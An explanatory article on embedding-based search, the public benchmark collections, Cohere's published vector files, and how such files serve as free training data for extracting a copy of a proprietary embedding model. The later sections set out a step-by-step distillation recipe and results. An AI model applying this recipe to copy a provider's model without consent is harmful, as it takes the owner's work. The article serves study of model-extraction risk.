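# Published embeddings as free training data for copying proprietary embedding models

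## Embedding models, search, and copying a model through its outputs

A text embedding model is a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, called an embedding or vector. Its developers train it so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A computer can then find related texts by comparing their vectors, even when the texts share no words. Many search engines work this way, as do many chatbots that look up documents before answering. Companies such as OpenAI and Cohere sell access to their own embedding models. Cohere has also published the vectors that one of its models produces for standard research collections. Researchers use such files to study search, and anyone can use them to train an imitation of the paid model.

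### Searching by vectors

Real vectors are long. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* guide gives default lengths of 1,536 numbers for the company's smaller model and 3,072 for its larger one. Three numbers are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose someone searches for "how do bees make honey", and a model gives this query the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). The collection holds three passages, with vectors invented here for illustration:

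| Passage | Vector | Dot product with the query |
|---|---|---|
| Workers dry nectar in the comb until it thickens. | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| Beeswax candles burn slowly and smell faintly sweet. | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 |
| The central bank left interest rates unchanged. | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.36 |

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the first passage that is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96, the highest of the three, so the search returns the nectar passage first, even though that passage contains neither "bees" nor "honey".

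The dot product has a weakness: it grows with the length of a vector as well as with its direction. If the model had made the candle vector three times as long, (0, 1.8, 2.4), its dot product with the query would be 1.08 and the candles would come out on top. Cosine similarity removes this effect by dividing by both lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The candle passage scores 0.36 however long its vector is. Providers often scale every vector to length 1 in advance, as OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ* describes, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine. Straight-line distance then gives the same ranking, because the squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2 cos(a, b).

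A passage's vector does not depend on the query, so a search engine can compute the passage vectors once and store them. For each new query, it embeds only the query and looks for the closest stored vectors, a step called nearest-neighbour search. With millions of passages, engines usually use approximate methods, which skip most of the comparisons but occasionally miss one of the closest vectors.

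### The collections that search researchers share

To compare search methods, researchers need a fixed set of texts, a set of queries, and human judgements of which texts answer which queries. These judgements are expensive, so much of the field relies on a few public collections.

MS MARCO, from Microsoft, is the most important of them here. In *MS MARCO*, Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) sampled 1,010,916 anonymised questions from the logs of the Bing search engine and extracted 8,841,823 passages from about 3.6 million web documents. These passages are version 1 of the collection, which Microsoft lets anyone download free for non-commercial research. Papers often give the number of queries as about 809,000, which is the training portion. It contains the 808,731 queries left after subtracting the 101,093 for development, listed in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for msmarco-passage/dev*,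 and the 101,092 for evaluation, listed in its *Dataset Card for msmarco-passage/eval*.

MS MARCO usually marks only one passage as an answer to each training query, although other passages may answer it just as well. Better test sets for the same passages come from the Deep Learning Track at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations in which the US standards institute NIST judges the results. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes the first edition, for which NIST's assessors judged 43 passage queries, with more than 200 judgements per query on average. They graded each passage from 0 (unrelated to the query) through 1 (related, but no answer) and 2 (some answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other material) to 3 (dedicated to the query, with the exact answer). *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra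 and colleagues, 2021) reports that the next edition added 54 queries. Papers usually call the two test sets DL19 and DL20.

A model trained on MS MARCO may do well on Bing questions and badly on anything else. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark, *BEIR*, to detect this. It gathers 18 English datasets covering nine kinds of search task, including fact checking, biomedical search and finding duplicate questions, in collections that range from 3,633 documents to almost 15 million. The tests are "zero-shot", meaning that the model has not trained on the datasets used to test it. Thakur and colleagues found that a model's score on the kind of data it was trained on was a poor predictor of its score elsewhere, and that several neural models scored lower than BM25, a keyword-matching formula from the 1990s.

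The habit of testing on the same collections grew out of a period when the field could not check its own results. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021) recount in *MS MARCO*, a later paper on the benchmark's record, that before the benchmark existed, researchers tested neural search methods largely on proprietary, synthetic or non-English data. Nobody could easily compare the methods with one another or with a well-tuned older system, and some in the field doubted that there was any progress. Shared collections make results comparable, but anyone can test on them repeatedly and publish only the best run, so a gain may reflect luck or overfitting. They also matter for copying because everyone in the field already holds the same texts under the same identifying numbers.

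### Two scores: nDCG@10 and Recall@100

Most results on these collections come as nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. It rewards a system for finding good passages and for putting the best ones first. In a common version, each of the ten results contributes its grade divided by a discount that grows with its rank:

DCG@10 = sum over ranks i = 1 to 10 of grade(i) / log₂(i + 1)

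Dividing this sum by the sum for the best possible ordering gives a score from 0 to 1.

For example, assessors might find one passage of grade 3, three of grade 2 and one of grade 1 for a query. Suppose a system returns ten results with the grades 2, 0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The result at rank 1 contributes 2 / 1 = 2, the one at rank 3 contributes 3 / 2 = 1.5, and the one at rank 6 contributes 1 / 2.81 = 0.36, for a total of 3.86. A perfect system would have returned 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 and then zeros, for a total of 6.51. So nDCG@10 is 3.86 / 6.51 = 0.59, which papers often print as 59. If the system had swapped its first and third results, it would have scored 0.67. Researchers average the score over all queries in a test set. Thakur and colleagues chose nDCG@10 as BEIR's single measure because it works for datasets with either graded or yes-or-no judgements.

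Recall@100 is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the first hundred results, in any order. On the TREC passage sets, only grades 2 and 3 count as relevant, so the query above has four relevant passages. Two are in the top ten. If a third is at rank 40 and the fourth is not in the first hundred, Recall@100 is 3 / 4 = 0.75. The measure matters in systems that fetch a hundred candidates quickly and then re-order them with a slower, more accurate model, because that second model can only re-order the passages it is given.

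### Selling the vectors, keeping the weights

A neural network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set in training, determine its behaviour. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its owner, so a provider that wants to charge for use keeps them on its own servers and offers an API, an interface through which a customer's program sends text and receives the vector. Customers pay by the token, a word or fragment of a word. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (Tamber, Xian and Lin, 2024) lists prices of $0.13 per million tokens for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and $0.10 for Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. Cohere also has customers declare a text's purpose, with separate settings for search queries and documents, so the same sentence may get a different vector in each role.

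The customer can't see the model's inner layers but still gets a lot of information from its output. A paid classifier might return one word, such as "spam", whereas an embedding API returns the model's entire final output, which is a thousand numbers or more.

A model's outputs can be enough to rebuild its behaviour. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) named the technique, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators, and used it to compress large models into small ones that need less computation to run. In one test, a small network for reading handwritten digits made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 when it also learned to match the outputs of a larger network, which made 67.

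Model extraction is the reconstruction of a model from its outputs, by distillation or any other method, without the owner's consent. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that it worked against the paid prediction services of Amazon and BigML. With 650 to 4,013 queries, they recovered models that agreed with the originals on every input tested. Those models were simple, and for some of them the attack amounted to solving equations for the unknown weights. To copy a large embedding model, a copier instead trains a student on text–vector pairs, each made up of a text and the vector that the teacher gives it.

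### What a copier may want

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates two goals of extraction. A copy has high accuracy if it does the task well, and high fidelity if it gives the same outputs as the original, including its mistakes. The distinction matters in practice for embeddings because a vector is useful only when compared with other vectors.

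A copier may want only to match the teacher's search quality. The copier then embeds both queries and passages with the copy, so the copy's vectors need not resemble the teacher's. In the honey example, suppose the copy moves the last number of every vector to the front. The query becomes (0, 0.8, 0.6), the nectar passage (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the candle passage (0.8, 0, 0.6). All dot products among the copy's vectors stay the same, including the query's 0.96 with the nectar passage and 0.36 with the candle passage, so the copy searches exactly as well as the original.

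The other aim is to reproduce the teacher's vectors, so that the copy's vectors can be mixed with them. The reshuffled copy fails at this. Its query vector has a dot product of 0.64 with the teacher's vector for the nectar passage and 0.96 with the teacher's vector for the candle passage, so the wrong passage ranks first. Separately trained models differ in much more complicated ways than a reshuffle, and their vectors can't be mixed either. Even successive models from one company may be incompatible. On its *Cohere Embed 4* page, Oracle tells customers upgrading from Embed 3 to reprocess all their documents and build a new index.

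A compatible copy is useful because someone with millions of documents already embedded by the paid model could embed new queries with the copy, without paying per query or showing the queries to the provider. A copy that matched every vector would also match every search ranking, but matching the rankings doesn't make a copy compatible, as the reshuffled copy shows.

In practice, copies don't match the teacher perfectly, so researchers test them in two ways. Tamber and colleagues scored their copies once with the copy embedding only the queries and the teacher's vectors used for the passages, and once with the copy embedding both. Vujanic and Rückstieß (2025) ran the same two tests in *LEAF* on a 23-million-parameter student they had distilled from a 109-million-parameter teacher. On BEIR, the student kept 96.1% of the teacher's nDCG@10 when it embedded everything and 97.7% when it embedded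 only the queries. The second setup did better because only the query embeddings carried the student's errors.

LEAF's training needed neither relevance judgements nor access to the teacher model's internals. Vujanic and Rückstieß point out that it works on any model for which someone can obtain text–vector pairs. A copier can buy these pairs through the API or download vectors that the provider has already published. Buying them lets the copier choose the texts, but it costs money and requires an account that the provider can monitor, slow down or close. Published vectors cover only texts the provider chose, but they are free, as Tamber and colleagues remark of Cohere's files, and using them requires no requests to the API.

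A published file of a proprietary model's vectors for publicly available texts is a complete training set for copying that model. Researchers value the file because it records exactly where the model places each text, and a copy can be trained to reproduce those same positions.

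## What providers have published and what researchers do with it

In April 2023 Cohere put embeddings of Wikipedia passages on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Cohere's *The Embedding Archives* (2023) offered them as free downloads in ten languages, plus the Simple English edition, so that developers could get started quickly. Cohere made the embeddings with its multilingual-22-12 model, which returns 768 numbers per passage. The English edition had 35 million passages. The rounded figures in the announcement add up to 93 million passages across all editions, while Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, gives a total of 94 million.

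Each row of these files is a ready-made training pair of a passage and its vector. Cohere also documented the model's exact input, which was the article's title, a space, and then the passage. Anyone copying the model needs this detail, because a student model trained on the passage alone would learn from different text than the teacher embedded.

Cohere used the same model to embed MIRACL, a search benchmark built from Wikipedia passages in 18 languages. This time Cohere published vectors for the queries as well as the passages, along with test scores. The model averaged an nDCG@10 of 51.7 over the ten languages where a comparison was possible, against 34.7 for keyword search in Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine.

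### The larger releases of 2023 and 2024

Between November 2023 and January 2024, Cohere published three more collections of text embedded with its third-generation models, which return 1,024 numbers per text. *wikipedia-2023-11-embed-multilingual-v3* covers Wikipedia in more than 300 languages. *msmarco-v2-embed-english-v3* (2023) covers the second version of MS MARCO, which is far larger than the first, and the third collection contains the same passages embedded with the multilingual model. The user renoki-co recorded 247 million rows for Wikipedia and 138 million for multilingual MS MARCO in *Rerank/Embed*, a public list of datasets. The English MS MARCO file also has 138 million rows.

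Cohere released *beir-embed-english-v3* (2023) in stages, adding the MS MARCO part on 19 December 2023 and the part for Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, on 2 January 2024. The whole release has vectors for 48.1 million documents and includes the text of 29.2 million of them. For the other 18.9 million, which belong to four of the datasets, Cohere supplied only identifiers and vectors and referred users to the BEIR project for the texts.

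In March 2024 Cohere added a compressed version of the Wikipedia vectors. Reimers (2024) explained in *Cohere int8 & binary Embeddings* that searching all of Wikipedia means storing 250 million vectors, and memory is expensive. At four bytes per number, the vectors take about a terabyte. The int8 format uses one byte per number, which cuts the storage to a quarter, and the binary format uses one bit, which cuts it to one thirty-second.

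The last big release was for TREC RAG 2024, a shared evaluation of systems that find passages and then write an answer from them. Hugging Face's *msmarco v2.1 embed english v3* page offers vectors for all 113,520,750 passages in the task's collection. Cohere's *trec-rag-2024-index* packages the collection as a compressed index that people can search on a laptop.

| Cohere release | Date | Model | Texts | Numbers per vector | Licence for the vectors | Status |
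|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2022 text | April 2023 | multilingual-22-12 | about 94 million | 768 | Apache 2.0 | Missing by March 2026; partial backups exist |
| MIRACL | 2023 | multilingual-22-12 | passages and queries in 18 languages | 768 | Apache 2.0 | English file missing by March 2026; users report mirrors |
| Wikipedia, November 2023 text | November 2023; compressed version March 2024 | embed-multilingual-v3.0 | 247 million | 1,024 | None shown for the full version | Online in February 2025; covered by Cohere's notice of a move |
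| MS MARCO v2 | December 2023 | embed-english-v3.0 and embed-multilingual-v3.0 | 138 million for each model | 1,024 | None shown for the English file | Covered by Cohere's notice of a move |
| BEIR | December 2023 to January 2024 | embed-english-v3.0 | 48.1 million | 1,024 | None shown | Moved to the CohereLabs account |
| TREC RAG 2024, vectors | 2024 | embed-english-v3.0 | 113.5 million | 1,024 | Apache 2.0 | Online in April 2026 |
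| TREC RAG 2024, search index | 2024 | Embed v3 | 113.5 million | 1,024, compressed | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | Covered by Cohere's notice of a move |

The licences follow no consistent pattern. Cohere released the TREC RAG vectors under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the files, including for profit. It released an index built from the same passages under CC BY-NC-SA, which forbids commercial use and requires people who share an adapted version to use the same terms. For three of the largest releases, the header of the download page shows no licence. The texts have their own terms. For example, the TREC RAG passages remain under Microsoft's licence for MS MARCO.

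### Vectors published by other people

Anyone with an API account can embed a public collection and post the result, so a provider's vectors may circulate even if the provider never released any. In *Vector Search with OpenAI Embeddings*, Lin, Pradeep and colleagues (2023) embedded the original MS MARCO passages with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which returns 1,536 numbers per text. They made the vectors available so that others could rerun their experiments.

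Papers on nearest-neighbour search use other sets of OpenAI vectors. *Neighborhood Stability as a Measure of Nearest Neighbor Searchability* (2026) uses 2.7 million ada-002 vectors for Natural Questions, licensed under Apache 2.0. *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search for Modern AI* (2026) uses a million texts from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, with 1,536- and 3,072-dimensional vectors from the newer text-embedding-3-large.

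Third parties have posted Cohere vectors too. Weaviate, which makes a vector database, shares *wiki-sample*, a sample of Wikipedia embedded with Cohere's multilingual v3 model, under the permissive BSD licence. InsightHub, a Hugging Face account with a single member, hosts files whose names combine Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 with RefinedWeb and Sphere, two large collections of web text. Nothing on the account's page connects it to Cohere.

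### Testing nearest-neighbour search

Published vectors are especially convenient for people who build fast search methods. A benchmark needs a large set of stored vectors, a smaller set of query vectors, and each query's true nearest neighbours, which come from comparing the query with every stored vector. The researcher then runs the fast method and counts how many of those neighbours it finds. If it returns nine of the ten true nearest neighbours, its recall is 0.9. Unlike the Recall@100 used to judge search quality, this measure doesn't depend on whether a person would find the passages relevant, only on whether the fast method reproduces the results of the full comparison.

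For TREC RAG 2024, Cohere supplied 1,677 query vectors and the exact top 1,000 passages for each. Finding those passages meant comparing every query with all 113,520,750 passages, which took about 190 billion dot products. Anyone who downloads the file can test a new method without repeating that computation.

Such a test doesn't use the texts. One volunteer's copy of the Cohere data, described in Hugging Face's *Cohere Wikipedia Embeddings Backup (fvecs)*, contains only vectors and still works for this purpose. It would be much less useful to someone copying the model, because by itself it contains no text–vector pairs.

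The test also doesn't depend on one company's model. Researchers want vectors that resemble what search engines handle today, and the standard older sets don't. In *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search for Modern AI*, the legacy sets include image descriptors with 96 to 960 numbers per vector, while the modern sets go up to 3,072. But four of the six modern sets come from open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Neighborhood Stability as a Measure of Nearest Neighbor Searchability* likewise includes both the Natural Questions vectors from OpenAI and MS MARCO vectors from a small open model.

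RAPIDS, a project that makes data software for graphics processors, built its *Wiki-all Dataset* using the non-English texts from Cohere's Wikipedia files, but did not use Cohere's vectors. It added English texts from another source, split everything into new pieces and embedded them with an open model. The dataset has 88 million vectors of 768 numbers, 10,000 query vectors and the true nearest neighbours of each query.

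### Baselines that anyone can rerun

Lin and colleagues argued that companies could search vectors with Lucene, an open-source search library that many of them already run, instead of the dedicated vector database that vendors said they needed. Lucene can build an HNSW index, a network that links each vector to some of its near neighbours. A search follows these links towards the query, so it doesn't have to check every vector. Lin and colleagues demonstrated this on MS MARCO with OpenAI vectors, covering every step from the passages to the search scores.

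To repeat that demonstration, a reader needs the passage vectors, the query vectors and the relevance judgements. The texts are optional because the judgements refer to passages by number. A reader could use an open model with vectors of similar length to show that Lucene can search long vectors, but would need the vectors from OpenAI's model to reproduce the paper's search scores.

Researchers can also use Cohere's BEIR files to check the scores Cohere claims for embed-english-v3.0. The files include queries, documents and judgements, and the accompanying script computes nDCG@10 without contacting Cohere. The claimed scores include 71.81 on SciFact, a test of finding evidence for scientific claims, and 25.90 on Climate-FEVER, a similar test for claims about the climate.

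The files only cover the model in its default mode, though. In ArguAna, one of the BEIR datasets, the task is to find an argument that refutes a given one. Embedding models retrieve similar texts, so they tend to return arguments on the same side. According to Cohere, adding an instruction to the input raises the score on ArguAna from 53.98 to 61.5, and a comparable instruction raises the score on Climate-FEVER to 38.4. Anyone who wanted to check either improvement would have to buy new vectors, because the published ones are not enough.

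### Shared tasks and teaching code

TREC RAG is a shared task, in which many teams work on the same collection and the organisers compare their results. Participants had to search 113.5 million passages, and the vectors for these fill 465 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Many university groups don't have a machine with that much memory. Cohere's compressed index runs in a few hundred megabytes, and the company reports that it keeps 97% of the search quality of an uncompressed one. A team using it could therefore concentrate on the new part of the task, writing good answers from the passages.

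This use needs the texts, since a system can't write an answer from a list of numbers. It also ties the team to Cohere, because embedding a new question to search the index requires a Cohere API key. Teams that use their own search method don't need the vectors.

Teaching code has similar requirements on a smaller scale. A Cohere notebook loads the first 1,000 passages of Simple English Wikipedia. To search them, the learner sends a question to the API, computes dot products with the stored vectors and prints the best passages. A notebook from Vespa, which makes a search engine, uses the compressed files. It takes the first 10,000 passages of German Wikipedia, searches their one-bit vectors and then re-scores the results to improve accuracy.

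| Use | Needs the text? | Needs published query vectors? | Needs one particular proprietary model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of nearest-neighbour search | No | Yes, or stored vectors set aside as queries | No |
| Baseline for a paid model | No, if the identifiers match the judgements | Yes, to avoid the API | Yes |
| Shared task with a supplied index | Yes | No, if teams embed new questions through the API | Yes, for teams that use the index |
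| Teaching code | Yes, to show the results | No, if learners use the API | Yes, because query and passages must match |

For the last two rows, the organiser or teacher could rebuild the files with an open model instead of the paid one. The baseline has to use the paid model because that is the model being studied.

### What a research group saves

The price of making such a file is easy to estimate:

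cost = number of texts × tokens per text × price per token

Zilliz's *Cohère / embed-multilingual-v3.0* lists Cohere's multilingual model at $0.10 per million tokens, the same price as the English one. Passage lengths are less certain. RAPIDS gives 104 tokens for the passages in Cohere's older Wikipedia files. The newer English passages seem to be about as long. A text-only copy by the user krasserm has 41,488,110 of them in 20.3 gigabytes, or 490 bytes each with title and web address, which is a little over 120 tokens at roughly four characters per token. The TREC RAG passages are longer; the first two in the file have about 1,270 characters each, or some 300 tokens. For the original MS MARCO, 100 tokens is a round and fairly generous assumption.

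| Collection | Texts | Tokens per text | Total tokens | Cost at $0.10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, version 1 | 8.84 million | 100 | 0.88 billion | $88 |
| Wikipedia 2023-11, English | 41.5 million | 104 | 4.3 billion | $431 |
| Wikipedia 2023-11, all languages | 247 million | 104 | 25.7 billion | $2,569 |
| TREC RAG 2024 | 113.5 million | 300 | 34.1 billion | $3,406 |

These figures are rough. *Indexing All of Wikipedia on a Laptop*, an article on Planet Cassandra, a site for users of the Cassandra database, estimates that embedding all of Wikipedia costs near $5,000, almost twice the estimate above. That cost would mean about 200 tokens per passage. It may well be more accurate for the full collection, because many scripts need more tokens than English for the same content.

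None of these sums is a serious obstacle for a well-funded laboratory. A group that only wants MS MARCO saves less than $100 on Cohere's model, or about $115 if it would otherwise have used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large at $0.13 per million tokens. The saving starts to matter for a student with no budget, for a group comparing several paid models on several collections, and for the very large files. If fifty groups each downloaded the TREC RAG vectors instead of sending the same 113 million passages through the API, they would together avoid about $170,000 in fees.

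Some people want the files. In 2024, Renoki-co's list showed 8,140 downloads for the full Wikipedia 2023-11 vectors. Hugging Face counts downloads by the month, and the count doesn't show why the files were downloaded. The downloads could have come from researchers, students, automated tests and copiers.

### What survives when a model is retired

A more lasting benefit is that published vectors don't change. Providers replace their models and may stop serving the old ones, and then nobody outside the company can embed a test collection with them again. If the query and passage vectors are both public, other researchers can still repeat the search, recompute its nDCG@10 and find out which queries went wrong. They can also test a new nearest-neighbour method on the same vectors as an old one.

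*Cohere-1M Wikipedia 768-d Embeddings*, posted by YoKONCy, contains a million of Cohere's 2022 vectors, along with 1,000 query vectors and the 1,000 true nearest neighbours of each query. Xiao, Wang and Li used this set to test QuIVer, a nearest-neighbour method they published in 2026. The Cohere model was by then more than three years old, but its age hardly matters for their purpose.

An archive of embeddings is much less useful without the original model if it has no query vectors. The 2022 Wikipedia archive contains only passages, and Cohere's sample code calls the API to embed each question. Without the model, someone could still group the passages by topic or find passages similar to a given one, but could not search them with a new question. A compatible copy would restore that ability, so a researcher without access to the original model may have a legitimate reason to copy it as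 a commercial copier would.

The documentation needs preserving as well. YoKONCy's page names the model as "embed-english-v2.0 (multilingual-22-12)", which combines two different names, and describes the texts as articles. Cohere's original page named only multilingual-22-12, and the texts were passages. Small errors like these don't matter in a speed test, but they could mislead someone trying to reproduce a search score or train a copy.

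### The missing files

By March 2026, some of the 2022 files were no longer available at their web addresses. On Hugging Face's forum, GRB reported in *Help* that Simple English Wikipedia and the English MIRACL passages returned 404 ("page not found") errors. A second user had the same problem, and someone asked an administrator to respond. The thread contains no answer from Cohere.

Cohere's research arm, formerly Cohere For AI, took the name Cohere Labs in April 2025, and Cohere announced in a notice on Hugging Face that it had moved its models and datasets to the CohereLabs organisation. By September 2026, the old account address led to Cohere Labs. The BEIR vectors evidently moved too, since their loading instructions use the new account name. The page for the TREC RAG vectors was working in April 2026, although its sample code still used the old name.

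The one-sentence notice doesn't list the datasets, explain why Cohere moved them or mention the 2022 files. Neither the notice nor the forum thread establishes whether Cohere deleted the missing files, made them private or lost them in the move.

Copies exist in several places. Someone replying to GRB pointed to mirrors of the Simple English, German and English Wikipedia files and of MIRACL on Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting site, and to small samples that Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, hosts for speed tests. The volunteer who made the vectors-only backup wrote that the original link was inactive and asked anyone who still had the documentation to add it. Apache 2.0 allows such reposting, so the owners of these copies don't have to take them down when the originals are removed.

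In May 2026, Cohere's teaching notebook still contained code to load the missing Simple English file. The announcement from April 2023, which included a download command for the same file, was still online in December 2026.

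## Training a copy from texts and their vectors

Anyone with a file of texts and their vectors can train a copy using free software. Early experiments gave the attacker some advantages. In 2023, Dziedzic and colleagues copied sentence embedding models built on TinyBERT, BERT base and RoBERTa large, three language models that anyone can download. Tamber and colleagues point out that in some of these experiments, the attacker knew the model's design and training data, and could start the copy from the same language model or a similar one. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), the attacker also had unrestricted use of the API.

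Tamber and colleagues tried the attack on two commercial models without knowing how either was built. They posted their paper in June 2024 and published a revised version, with a larger copied model and more tests, in the Findings of the NAACL conference in April 2025.

### The recipe

The two teachers were OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which returns up to 3,072 numbers per text, and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, which returns 1,024. Each copy started as BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT already encodes a good deal about English words and grammar, so the training only has to teach it to reproduce the teacher's vector for each text. BERT base has 110 million parameters, and BERT large has about three times as many.

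The training texts came from version 1 of MS MARCO. Some of its 8.8 million passages are the beginning or end of another passage. Removing these left about 8.4 million, to which Tamber and colleagues added the 809,000 training queries. They set aside 400,000 passages and 100,000 queries to monitor progress, which left 8.7 million texts for training. They collected the teacher's vector for each text, but didn't use MS MARCO's judgements of which passage answers which query.

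For each text, training works like this:

1. The copier puts "Query: " or "Document: " in front of the text, so that the copy can treat the two roles differently, as Cohere's model does.
2. BERT splits the text into tokens and, in its last layer, computes a list of numbers for each token. The list has 768 numbers in BERT base and 1,024 in BERT large.
3. The copy averages these lists into one.
4. A linear layer turns the average into a vector as long as the teacher's. Each number it produces is a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, and training sets the weights.
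5. The training program compares the result with the teacher's vector and adjusts all the copy's weights slightly to bring the two closer together.

A BERT large copy of Cohere's model can skip the linear layer, because both produce 1,024 numbers.

The comparison in the last step uses the cosine loss. For a batch of n texts, where tᵢ is the teacher's vector for a text and sᵢ is the copy's,

loss = 1 − (1/n) × sum over i of (tᵢ · sᵢ) / (|tᵢ| × |sᵢ|)

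The loss is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the teacher's vectors and the copy's. In the honey example, the teacher gives the nectar passage the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). Early in training, the copy might give it (0, 0.6, 0.8), for a cosine of 0.48 and a loss of 0.52. Later, the copy might give it (0.576, 0.768, 0.28). The cosine is then 0.6 × 0.576 + 0.8 × 0.768 = 0.96, and the loss falls to 0.04.

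That remaining error may not matter. The teacher's vector for the query was (0.8, 0.6, 0), and its dot product with the copied passage vector is 0.92, instead of the correct 0.96. The candle passage scores only 0.36, so the nectar passage still comes first.

A vector also gives the copy much more information than a relevance judgement, because it provides a target for each of 1,024 or 3,072 numbers, while a judgement only ranks one passage above others. On one graphics card, the full training took 104 hours for BERT base and 268 hours for BERT large.

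### Why the last layer can go

After training, a copier who only wants good search can discard the linear layer and use the averaged list from BERT as the embedding, even though the training program never compared that list with anything. The linear layer's output is longer but contains no information that the list lacks, because each number in it is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list.

The layer could still change the rankings. If h is the short list and W is the table of weights, the long vector is Wh, and the dot product of two long vectors is

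(Wh₁) · (Wh₂) = h₁ᵀ (WᵀW) h₂

If WᵀW is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, W stretches all directions about equally, and the cosines stay about the same. The training doesn't guarantee this, so Tamber and colleagues compared retrieval with the full and shorter vectors from their BERT base copies, averaging nDCG@10 over six test sets. The copy of Cohere's model scored 55.4 with its full 1,024 numbers and 55.3 with 768. The copy of OpenAI's model scored 53.3 with 3,072 numbers and 53.8 with 768. The shorter vectors therefore work about as well for search, and for the OpenAI copy they take a quarter of the storage.

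Anyone who wants a copy compatible with the teacher has to keep the layer. Without it, the copy's vectors have 768 numbers and the teacher's have 1,024, and a dot product is only defined for vectors of the same length.

### How close the copies came

Tamber and colleagues tested their copies on the two TREC Deep Learning sets and on 17 BEIR datasets. Here the BERT large copy embeds both the queries and the passages:

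| Test | Teacher | Teacher's nDCG@10 | Copy's nDCG@10 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC Deep Learning | Cohere | 71.1 | 71.8 | 101% |
| TREC Deep Learning | OpenAI | 71.7 | 68.8 | 96% |
| BEIR | Cohere | 52.8 | 47.1 | 89% |
| BEIR | OpenAI | 52.5 | 46.7 | 89% |

The TREC results overstate how well the copies work in general. Apart from duplicates and a held-out portion, the copies had already trained on the teacher's vectors for the passages they ranked in those tests. The copy's small lead over Cohere's own model is also based on only 97 queries. BEIR is the fairer test of how well the copies reproduce the model in general, and on it they score about 10% lower than the teacher, which is still respectable for models trained only on MS MARCO.

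Tamber and colleagues also tested mixed searches, in which a copy embedded either the queries or the passages and the teacher embedded the other. As with LEAF, these usually scored higher on BEIR than using the copy for both. When the BERT large copy embedded the queries and Cohere's model embedded the passages, the BEIR average was 51.9, which is 98% of the score of Cohere's model alone. Someone who already holds Cohere's passage vectors could therefore search them with the copy and lose little accuracy.

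Some large failures don't show in the averages. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset in which the system has to find Wikipedia passages that support or refute a claim. Cohere's model scores 89.0 on it, but the BERT large copy scores only 70.7. The first version of the paper gives more detail on where the copies fail. The copies in that version were the size of BERT base and started from Contriever, a BERT base model with some extra training for search.

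| Dataset | Cohere | Copy embeds queries | Copy embeds both | OpenAI | Copy embeds queries | Copy embeds both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.0 | 86.8 | 67.7 | 84.7 | 71.2 | 61.6 |
| Natural Questions | 61.6 | 61.2 | 48.7 | 58.6 | 51.9 | 45.0 |
| TREC-COVID | 81.8 | 80.9 | 69.3 | 76.9 | 49.6 | 61.1 |
| HotpotQA | 70.7 | 68.9 | 66.3 | 69.7 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| SciFact | 71.8 | 72.1 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 66.8 | 65.9 |
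| BEIR average | 52.8 | 51.6 | 45.3 | 52.5 | 45.3 | 43.3 |

For Cohere, the copy's query vectors work well nearly everywhere, including on FEVER, but the FEVER score falls when the copy embeds the passages too. This is probably because an error in a query vector shifts the scores of similar passages in similar ways, while each passage vector has its own error. Among millions of passages, some irrelevant ones will end up too close to the query by chance. But this can't be the whole explanation, because HotpotQA also requires searching millions of Wikipedia passages, and its score falls much less.

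The copy of OpenAI's model, by contrast, scored 61.1 on TREC-COVID, a set of questions about the coronavirus, when it embedded both the queries and the passages, but only 49.6 when it embedded the queries and searched OpenAI's passage vectors. It had learned a fair amount of the original model's search ability on this topic but did not reproduce its vectors accurately, so it was more useful as a replacement for the paid model than as a way to search passages the paid model had already embedded.

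The copies also rank relevant passages too low more often than they miss them. In the same version, the copy of Cohere's model kept 86% of its teacher's nDCG@10 on BEIR but 94% of its Recall@100. A copier who re-orders the first hundred results with a second model would correct some of these ranking errors.

### How many texts a copier needs

To measure the effect of the amount of data, Tamber and colleagues trained BERT base copies on random samples of the texts. These are the averages over the two TREC sets, with the copy embedding both sides:

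| Training texts | Copy of Cohere's model | Copy of OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 67.5 | 59.4 |
| 400,000 | 69.8 | 64.9 |
| 8.7 million | 71.4 | 68.6 |
| Teacher's own score | 71.1 | 71.7 |

The copy of Cohere's model reached 95% of the teacher's score when trained on 100,000 texts, just over 1% of the data. Training took about six hours.

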